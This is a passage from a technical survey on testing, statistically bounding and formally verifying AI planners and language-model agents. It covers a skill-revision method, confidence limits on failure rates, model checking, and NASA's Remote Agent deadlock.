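2. SkillMorph counts how many failed and successful runs contain each action. If an action in a successful run introduced an error that the agent later fixed, that occurrence counts as evidence of failure.
3. It compares these counts with those from the previous cycle, adds them up across tasks, and uses a version of the Ochiai formula to pick the ten most suspicious actions.
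4. A language model searches the skills that the agent consulted for the guidance behind each action. It looks for unsuitable advice, missing conditions and contradictions, and records its reasons.
5. The model proposes revisions, selects the most valuable ones and combines them into a single change. The next cycle starts with the revised skills.

The comparison in step 3 multiplies each count by a weight:

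w = 2(N + 1) / (N + M + 2)

Here N is the count in this cycle and M is the count in the previous one. If an action appeared in three failed runs before a revision and one after it, w is 0.67, so SkillMorph gives the action less weight. If it appeared in no failed runs before the revision and two after it, w is 1.5.

#### Results on held-out tasks

The researchers tested SkillMorph on two benchmarks. SWE-Skills-Bench has 49 separate software skills with ten tasks each. SkillMorph revised each skill using five of its tasks, and the researchers tested the result on the other five, then swapped the two groups and started again from the original skill. CannBot is a set of 12 connected skills for writing programs for AI chips, with 15 tasks for revision and 15 for testing. The agent had three attempts at each test task. The table gives percentages and includes CAP-Evolve, the strongest of four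 rival methods:

| Benchmark and measure | Original skills | CAP-Evolve | SkillMorph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Skills-Bench: tasks solved at least once | 82.4 | 92.2 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Skills-Bench: successful attempts | 75.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |
| SWE-Skills-Bench: tasks solved all three times | 68.0 | 84.9 | 88.4 |
| CannBot: tasks solved at least once | 80.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| CannBot: successful attempts | 66.7 | 84.4 | 93.3 |
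| CannBot: tasks solved all three times | 46.7 | 73.3 | 93.3 |

The gain over the original skills on SWE-Skills-Bench is far too large to be due to chance. With SkillMorph, the agent succeeded more often on 126 of the 490 tasks and less often on 9. CAP-Evolve improved almost as many tasks, 122, but made 36 worse, so SkillMorph's main advantage was that it made fewer tasks worse. On CannBot, SkillMorph improved seven tasks and made none worse, a result that would occur by chance about once in 64 tries. Its lead over CAP-Evolve there is four successful attempts out of 45, too few to show which method is better.

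The researchers also tested SkillMorph with parts removed. When it wrote revisions directly from the suspicious actions, without first searching for the guidance behind them, the share of tasks solved all three times fell to 82.2% on SWE-Skills-Bench, and the number fell from 14 to 9 on CannBot. Running each revision task once per cycle instead of three times reduced the full system's results to 84.9% and 11 tasks. Removing the history of earlier cycles reduced the results least.

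A team that develops software for AI chips has accepted six sets of revisions from SkillMorph. On tasks that the agent could already complete, the average time fell from 124 to 73 minutes. This is weaker evidence than the benchmark results, because the same tasks were apparently used to guide the revisions and to measure the improvement.

#### Comparison with failure recovery analysis

| Step | Failure recovery analysis | SkillMorph |
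|---|---|---|
| Detect | Tests whether a failure follows an event unusually often | Ranks actions by how closely they go with failed runs, without a significance test |
| Map | Looks for vulnerable structures in the planner's stored knowledge | Looks for the written guidance that the agent had consulted |
| Explain | Uses a weak model of the planner | Uses a language model's reading of the guidance and the logs |
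| Change | Recommends modifications to the developers | Writes and applies a revision, then repeats the cycle |

Both procedures use counts only to identify suspected causes of failure, so the explanations need separate evidence. Howe's 1992 repair of Phoenix provided some evidence by reducing failures overall, and SkillMorph's tests on held-out tasks provide some for its revisions as a group. These results don't show that every revision helped or that each explanation was correct.

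SkillMorph's use of history relies on a weaker inference. The researchers reason that only the skills differ between two cycles, so a change in the counts reflects the latest revision. But with only three runs per task, the counts can easily change by chance. If an action occurs in every run and each run has a 50% chance of failing, the number of failed runs containing it will differ between two cycles 69% of the time, even without a revision. This may partly explain why removing the history made so little difference.

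### The remaining failure rate

A successful repair can still leave many failures. For the planner that failed in 40 of 200 runs, the 95% interval for the remaining failure rate is about 15% to 26%. Fixing more bugs may not bring the rate down to zero. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) define the reliability of a real-time planning system as the probability that it plans and carries out a response before the deadline. They point out that even a planner with no bugs can fail by this definition because of how AI planning programs work. For instance, a correct search may take too long.

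If the developers see no failures at all, they can still calculate an upper limit. A planner that fails with probability p in each run gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% for 300 runs gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099

The developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If it were higher, fewer than 1 in 20 batches of 300 runs would have no failures. For n runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

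The Wald interval, the simplest textbook interval, is useless here because its width depends on the observed rate, so after no failures it extends from 0% to 0%. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true rate at least as often as the stated confidence level. The 15% to 26% interval above was also calculated with this method.

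### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking estimates a failure rate by simulation and guarantees the precision of the estimate. The developers supply a simulator of the system and a property to check, such as "no bulldozer is ever trapped". The checker runs the simulator many times and reports how often the property failed, with a confidence interval.

A widely used formula for the number of runs is the Okamoto bound:

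n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 18,445. Cutting the error to a tenth of a point would take a hundred times as many runs. The bound holds for any true rate, but it requires more runs than necessary. Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision. It needs the most runs when the rate is near 50%, and far fewer when the rate is close to zero.

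Many tools do not provide the guarantee. Budde and colleagues found that of ten tools that let users specify the precision, only two used a sound method by default. Several others recalculate the interval after each run and stop when it is narrow enough. A lucky series of successes narrows the interval, so such a tool can stop while its estimate of the failure rate is still too low.

The method can treat a learned policy as a black box. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version in which the policy picks each action and a formal, executable model of the task determines what happens next. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how accurately the model represents the task.

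Speed is the main obstacle for planners that use language models. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026), adding a single language-model agent to a simulation increased the time for twenty runs from about two seconds to 8,917 seconds. At that speed, 18,445 runs on one machine would take 95 days.

Little work of this kind has been done on language-model agents so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes only one study that treats safety as a probability. The survey suggests requirements such as a chance below 1% that an agent accesses data without first confirming the user's identity. Showing at 95% confidence that an agent meets this requirement would take 299 independent runs without a violation.

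### Very low failure rates

A limit of 1% is of little use for a system that could kill people. The standard for catastrophic failures in passenger aircraft is about one per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software to that level. If the software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

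Developers might instead try to predict the rate from their progress in fixing bugs. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because the rarest bugs take the longest to appear.

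*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in testing a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to the harm it could do.

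They also asked what a person with no prior opinion about a program should conclude after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, or have strong evidence from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini considered good development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proofs as sources of such evidence, and concluded that even together they fell well short of the highest reliability requirements.

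Faster computers have weakened the argument about testing time. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation makes far more testing feasible, and say they never meant to set a fixed limit for all systems. But after enough simulated runs, the main doubt is whether the test equipment and the oracle are correct. If an oracle misses one failure in five, 300 passes put an upper bound of about 1.25% on the true failure rate, instead of 1%. If it always misses one particular kind of failure, no number of passes can bound how often that kind occurs.

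### When the tasks or the planner change

The 1% limit after 300 clean runs also assumes that the runs are independent. If the developers ran 30 tasks ten times each, and each task gave the same result every time, they effectively have 30 observations, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

The test tasks must also resemble those the planner will face in use. Suppose the invented planner fails in 18% of runs in strong wind and never in light wind. If 5% of the test tasks have strong wind, it fails in 0.9% of runs overall, within the 1% limit. In a season when half of the fires occur in strong wind, it would fail in 9% of runs. The developers could correct for this if they knew the failure rate for each kind of wind, but 300 test runs would include only about 15 in strong wind. The test tasks may also differ from real ones in ways the developers didn't think to record. Littlewood and Strigini note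 that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability estimate from one environment to another.

The planner can change without its developers doing anything. *AgentAssay* gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the language model's supplier has updated it. The websites and tools an agent uses can change in the same way. A failure rate therefore applies to a particular version of the whole system, including the model, and developers need to keep sampling runs after release to notice when the rate no longer holds.

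If developers fix a fault after run 250 and then see 50 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the repaired planner's failure rate is 5.8%, because only those 50 runs tested it. They could count some of the earlier runs if they could show that the change would not have affected them. That is sometimes possible for a conventional program, if the altered code did not run in those earlier runs. It is much harder for a new sentence in an agent's instructions, because the language model processes that sentence in every run.

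## When formal verification becomes possible and what it leaves out

Test runs can only put an upper limit on a planner's failure rate, whereas a proof can rule a failure out, though only in a model. Developers can attempt a proof once they have written formal descriptions of the system and the property it should have. They can sometimes do this early in a project for a single plan or a few hundred lines of code, but they may never manage it for a whole planner in a real environment.

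Researchers have proved that a plan works in a given model, that a planner's code is correct, that a task has no plan, that a policy never reaches an unsafe state, and that a model meets its requirements. These proofs need different inputs, and none covers everything that can go wrong in deployment.

### A valid plan

A plan validator is a program that checks whether a candidate plan solves a planning problem. It carries out the actions one at a time in the model, checks that each is allowed in the current state, and then checks that the final state meets the goal. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, credit Howey, Long and Fox with pioneering this approach in their 2004 validator, VAL. The check is the same whether a search program or a language model wrote the plan.

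Validators can have bugs too, especially when actions take time and overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator for the temporal part of PDDL 2.1, a standard language for planning problems, and proves that the validator follows a formal definition of what that part of the language means. The definition is written in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

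Even a perfect validator only checks a plan against the model. In an invented example, a fire-fighting planner's model states that fire always advances at 0.5 km an hour. A fire is 4 km from where the planner wants a fireline, so the model gives it 8 hours to arrive. In the plan, a bulldozer drives for an hour and then digs 6 km of line at 1 km an hour. The validator accepts the plan because the line is ready after 7 hours. But the model leaves out wind, and on the day a strong wind doubles the fire's speed:

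| Time | Bulldozer | Fire in the model | Fire in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Leaves its base | 4 km away | 4 km away |
| 1 hour | Starts digging | 3.5 km away | 3 km away |
| 4 hours | Has dug 3 of 6 km | 2 km away | Reaches the unfinished line |
| 7 hours | Would have finished | 0.5 km away | Has long since crossed |

A developer who looked for a bug in the planner or the validator would find none. The error is in the model, which allows the fire to arrive only at 8 hours, whereas the trace records it arriving at 4. Because the model is deterministic, this one record refutes it.

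The developer needs more runs to work out what the model lacks. If the fire crosses the line in 15 of 16 runs with strong wind and in 1 of 24 with light wind, wind is the obvious candidate, provided it was logged. The developer can then add wind to the model. For windy days, the validator will reject the old plan and accept one in which three bulldozers dig 2 km each and finish after 3 hours, although the new proof still doesn't allow for a bulldozer breaking down.

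### Correct planner code

A proof about a planner's code covers every plan it will ever produce. Abdulaziz and Kurz proved such a result for classical planning, in which each action has one certain result and takes no time. Their program translates a planning problem into a logical formula for plans of at most h steps. The formula has a variable for each fact and action at each step, such as "the bulldozer is at the bridge after step 2", and rules that connect them. For example, a bulldozer that drives away from the bridge at step 3 must be there after step 2. A SAT solver then looks for true and false values that satisfy the formula. If it finds a solution, the planner translates it back into a plan. Otherwise, the planner tries a larger h.

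The Isabelle/HOL proof establishes two main properties. If a plan of at most h steps exists, the formula has a solution, and any plan the program decodes from a solution is valid. The proof does not cover the small pieces of code that read and write files, or the core of Isabelle. The program also rejects problems in which an action's effects depend on the state it starts from.

The verified planner was about ten times slower than Madagascar, an unverified planner of the same type. But comparing the two exposed a bug in Madagascar, which sometimes reported that a problem had no plan of a certain length when one existed. A validator could not have found this bug, because Madagascar returned no plan to validate. The verified planner is therefore useful as a test oracle for the faster one, even if nobody wants to run it in the field.

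Most of the effort in formal verification goes into writing proofs. Abdulaziz and Kurz cite a report that the proofs for seL4, a verified operating system kernel, grew with the square of the size of the code, so doubling the code would quadruple the amount of proof.

### Tasks with no plan

When a planner reports that a task is impossible, it may be right, or its search may have a bug. A plan can be checked by executing it in the model, but a certificate that no plan exists has to rule out every possible sequence of actions. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that for most relevant kinds of planning, such a certificate can be exponentially long in the size of the task, unless NP and PSPACE, two classes of computational problem that most researchers believe are different, are the same. Careful design can keep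 the certificates short for large classes of classical planning problems.

Their own system deals with actions that take time. In their running example, somebody has to mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches. If the only match burns for five minutes and the repair takes six, no plan exists. The system proves such a result in three stages:

1. A verified program translates the problem into timed automata, which are simple machines with states and clocks.
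2. A fast but unverified model checker searches for a way to reach the goal, and produces a certificate if there is none.
3. A second verified program checks the certificate.

A bug in the model checker can therefore prevent a proof, but it cannot lead the system to accept a false one. The method needs a complete formal description of the task in which every number has a finite range. It also can't represent continuous change, such as the gradual spread of a fire.

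With a certificate, a developer can tell whether a task is impossible or the planner failed. Such certificates could have helped AIProbe in Flappy Bird, where an exhaustive search confirmed few of its "impossible" verdicts.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes a related kind of certificate, in which a planner outputs a plan together with a proof that no lower-cost plan exists. A standard proof checker can verify the proof. Such a proof could show that a policy's plan had the lowest possible cost, so the plan's starting state was not a bug.

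### Safe policies

Verifying a policy can mean proving something about a single decision or about whole runs, a distinction made in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026).

#### Single decisions

A proof about a single decision needs the policy's network, a set of inputs, and a list of unsafe actions for those inputs, but no model of the environment. For a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, the property to prove might be that the network never chooses "forward" as long as sensor noise stays within a given limit.

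One method calculates bounds on the network's outputs. For example, suppose the score for turning left is a and the score for going forward is a − 0.1, where a depends on the sensors and lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Left always scores higher, but a program that bounds each score separately gets 0.4 to 0.6 for left and 0.3 to 0.5 for forward. These ranges overlap, so the program can't rule out "forward". If it splits the range of a into four equal parts, the lowest score for left is above the highest score for forward in each part, and the proof succeeds. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially.

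A developer debugging a policy may prefer a map of all the inputs on which the policy chooses badly. Marzari and colleagues compare programs that calculate such maps. For a small aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

A policy can pass every check on single decisions and still fail. Marzari and colleagues point out that small errors can build up over a long run until the policy reaches an unsafe state.

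#### Whole runs

A proof about whole runs also needs a model of what each action can do. One approach, policy predicate abstraction, groups states by whether a few statements are true, such as "the fuel is below 5" and "the fire is within 1 km". Two statements give at most four groups, however many states there are. A program then draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy could move from at least one state in the first to at least one state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a group containing a starting state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

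Such a chain may be a false alarm, because one arrow may end at a different state from the one where the next begins. If it is, the program adds a statement that separates the two states and tries again. This refinement improves on the method's first version, from 2022, in which people had to supply the statements, according to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*.

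In 2026, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tried to verify neural policies for 26 planning tasks. The smallest task had at least 10,000 states and the largest at least 10⁴⁵. With a limit of 24 hours per task, the verifier proved four policies safe and one unsafe, and reached no result for the other 21. Simulation had already found unsafe runs for 18 of those 21. Testing thus settled far more cases than proof did, though it can only show that a policy is unsafe. For a new policy, it makes sense to test first and attempt a proof when the tests no longer find failures.

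Putrich and colleagues also trained a different type of network to imitate these policies. Its inner units are logical formulas, such as "x = 3 and y ≤ 5", which are easier for a program to reason about. The table shows the results for networks whose formulas used conditions from the task's own description:

| Policies | Average share of runs reaching the goal | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided after 24 hours |
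|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neural networks | 83% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Formula networks trained to copy the chosen action | 82% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula networks trained to copy the scores of all actions | 57% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Changing the type of network made verification faster but didn't produce more safe policies. In one case, a proof took 43 seconds instead of 22,528. But most of the extra verdicts were "unsafe", and the networks that were easiest to verify reached the goal much less often.

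If a policy can't be perfectly safe, developers may want a guaranteed limit on how often it fails. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They assume the worst starting state and the worst outcome wherever the model gives no probabilities. Their policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each, which is tiny by current standards.

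The program finished analysing 16 of 32 cases within 12 hours. For a policy that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours to prove that the worst-case probability was between 17% and 19%. That was the safest of the 16 results. In ten of the others, the probability was at least 95%. In another ten cases, the program ran out of time or memory after narrowing the probability only to between 10% and 100%. By comparison, five general-purpose model checkers solved only one case between them.

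These worst-case figures are not comparable with a failure rate from test runs. If a policy always fails from one starting state in a million and never from the others, its worst-case failure probability is 100%, but a tester who picks starting states at random will hardly ever see it fail.

Jain and colleagues offer a partial alternative, a search for the decision that made a failure unavoidable. In 86% of their unsafe runs, it proved that at least one decision was a fault. The search still needs a formal model of the task, but it doesn't have to explore everything the policy might do.

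None of this yet extends to planners that use large language models. Those models are transformers, which Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem in their survey. The usual methods for calculating bounds don't suit the mathematics inside transformers, and their decisions depend on histories of varying length. Marzari and colleagues also found no standard benchmarks for proofs about whole runs of any kind of policy. For now, developers with a formal model of the task can validate a plan that a language model has written, but they can't prove that its next plan will be valid.

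### A model that meets its requirements

All of these proofs assume that the model is correct. But Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) say in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems* that experience has shown most errors in planning systems are in the domain model, which can be inconsistent, incomplete or inaccurate.

Proof helps mainly with inconsistency. A developer can write a requirement such as "no bulldozer ever enters a burning area" and have a model checker examine every state that a finite model can reach. If the model violates the requirement, the checker returns the steps that led to the violation. But a model that leaves out wind could pass this check and still be wrong about real fires. In a paper for the same workshop, Becker and Smith list questions to ask about a model. One is whether it accurately captures the physical process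 it represents, which calculations within the model can't answer.

Developers can check a model of a program the same way they can check a model of a forest, and NASA did this for part of the Remote Agent.

### The Remote Agent executive

The executive carried out the planner's schedule on the Deep Space 1 probe by running many tasks at once. Tasks could conflict, for instance if one needed the camera on and another tried to turn it off, so a task had to lock a property such as "camera on" in a table before relying on it. A background program, the daemon, slept until something changed. If the camera failed despite the lock, the daemon was supposed to detect that the table no longer matched the state of the spacecraft and interrupt the tasks that depended on the locked property.

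#### The check before flight

In April and May 1997, while the Remote Agent was still under development, NASA researchers checked this part of the executive with SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run at the same time. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the work. The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of LISP code to a 500-line model of the operations on the lock table, with only a few tasks and properties. They checked two requirements:

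- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked property stops being true, every task that relies on it stops.

Errors in such programs often depend on the order in which the tasks take their steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in about 5.6 trillion. A model checker can cover them all because many orders pass through the same states. Two tasks have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, multiplied by the number of possible values of any shared data. SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states, depending on the version of the executive's model, and took at most 20 seconds.

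The check exposed five errors. One broke the first requirement, because the daemon could interrupt a task while it was releasing a lock. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against interruptions, but not the release. Three errors broke the second requirement, and the fifth only made the program run some code twice. The executive's programmers said they would probably not have found these errors otherwise, and that the work had also identified a major design flaw.

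One error was in how the daemon went to sleep. It first checked whether anything had changed and, if not, began to wait for a signal. If a change came between the check and the wait, the daemon missed the signal and kept waiting despite the problem. The researchers suggested making the check and the start of the wait a single step that nothing could interrupt.

They had simplified the code informally, without proving that the model preserved all of the code's errors. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, but the code may have contained others that the model left out. The model did not include the rest of the executive.

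#### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of the probe at 11:04 on the morning of 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, with 70% of the experiment's objectives complete, the ground team saw that the executive had not carried out a command. Two of its concurrent processes were each waiting for the other:

1. The first process checked for new signals from the second, found none, and decided to wait.
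2. Before it began waiting, the second process sent a signal, which woke nobody.
3. The first process began to wait for a signal that had already come and gone.
4. The second process waited for a reply that only the first could send.

This was the same mistake as in the daemon, in a different part of the executive. Over 300 hours of ground testing had not revealed it, because it appeared only with a specific timing and the testers had not anticipated the conditions in flight.

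By the same calculation as for clean runs, those 300 hours could only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one deadlock per 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock in the first 20 hours of flight would have been 18%, even if conditions in space had matched those on the ground.

The flight team collected what data they could from the spacecraft and had found the bug by late Tuesday afternoon. On Friday, they ran a six-hour scenario that completed the remaining objectives. They also wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

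#### The weekend experiment

Havelund and colleagues then tested whether their methods could have caught the bug in time. They had the source code but knew only that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. On Friday afternoon, one group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. On Saturday, the first group gave these lines to a second group without saying where it thought the error was. By Sunday morning, the second group had written a small Java model of the code. A tool called Java PathFinder translated the model for SPIN, which found the deadlock.

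This is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code, but weaker evidence that it would have found the bug unaided. People in both groups had already noticed, from reading the code, that it resembled the 1997 error.

The first check had missed the bug because the developers wrote the faulty code after that check had ended. The researchers had also set out to evaluate the technique rather than verify the whole executive, which they lacked the resources to do.

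### Proof early in development

The deadlock is a strong reason to attempt some proofs early. Statistical diagnosis relies on counting failures, and this bug caused none in thousands of runs on the ground and only one in flight. A model checker could have found the bug as soon as the code was written.

Small components are also easier to verify formally. Once the researchers had isolated the suspicious code, simplifying it for the model checker took about two hours. If proof effort does grow with the square of the code's size, proving two halves separately takes half as much work as proving the whole, though someone still has to show that the halves work together.

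A formal model goes out of date whenever the code changes. In 1997, building the model took about twelve person-weeks and checking it took about one, and the developers then wrote new code that the model didn't cover. A team that changes its planner every week can't spend twelve person-weeks modelling each version.

Havelund and colleagues spent eight months building Java PathFinder to automate the translation of programs, which people had been doing by hand. A second tool simplifies a program by replacing variables with true-or-false facts about them, and proves that each replacement is sound. The executive's code had counters that could grow without limit, which the tool replaced with facts such as "these two counters are equal". The tools remove much of the labour, but a person still has to choose the facts, and if they choose poorly, the checker can't settle the question. The tools also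 worked only on Java, and the executive was written in LISP.

Developers can reduce the problem by verifying the parts that change least. Fox and colleagues point out that a planning engine stays largely the same across applications, while each application needs its own domain model. A proof about the engine therefore stays valid longer. But it covers the part that, in their experience, contains fewer of the errors, although the Remote Agent planner's engine also had bugs.

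Knowing about an error found by proof can be useful even after the model is obsolete. The 1997 verification had identified a recognisable mistake, a check followed by an unprotected wait. Anyone who had searched the new code for that pattern could have found the deadlock without building a model.

It is therefore best to decide separately for each component when to verify it. Code that manages locks and signals is worth verifying early, because it is small, its requirements are easy to state, and its worst failures may never appear in a test. Developers learn more from running the planner than from verification until their descriptions of the domain model and the environment stop changing.

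| | Formal verification | Testing | Statistical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | An exact model of the system and an exact property | A planner that runs, a set of tasks and a test oracle | Many comparable traces with both failures and successes, and a weak model to explain the links |
| Finds | Any violation of the property in the model, however rare, if the analysis finishes | Failures on the chosen tasks, including those caused by things nobody thought to model | Events that failures follow unusually often |
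| Misses | Mistakes in the model, and requirements that nobody wrote down | Failures on other tasks or with other timing, and any that the oracle overlooks | Failures that have not yet happened, and causes that nobody logged |
| Permits one to claim | This failure cannot happen in this model | This version passed these tests and, if the tasks were a random sample of those in use, its failure rate is probably below a certain limit | This failure is linked to this event by more than chance, though showing that the event causes it takes an intervention |
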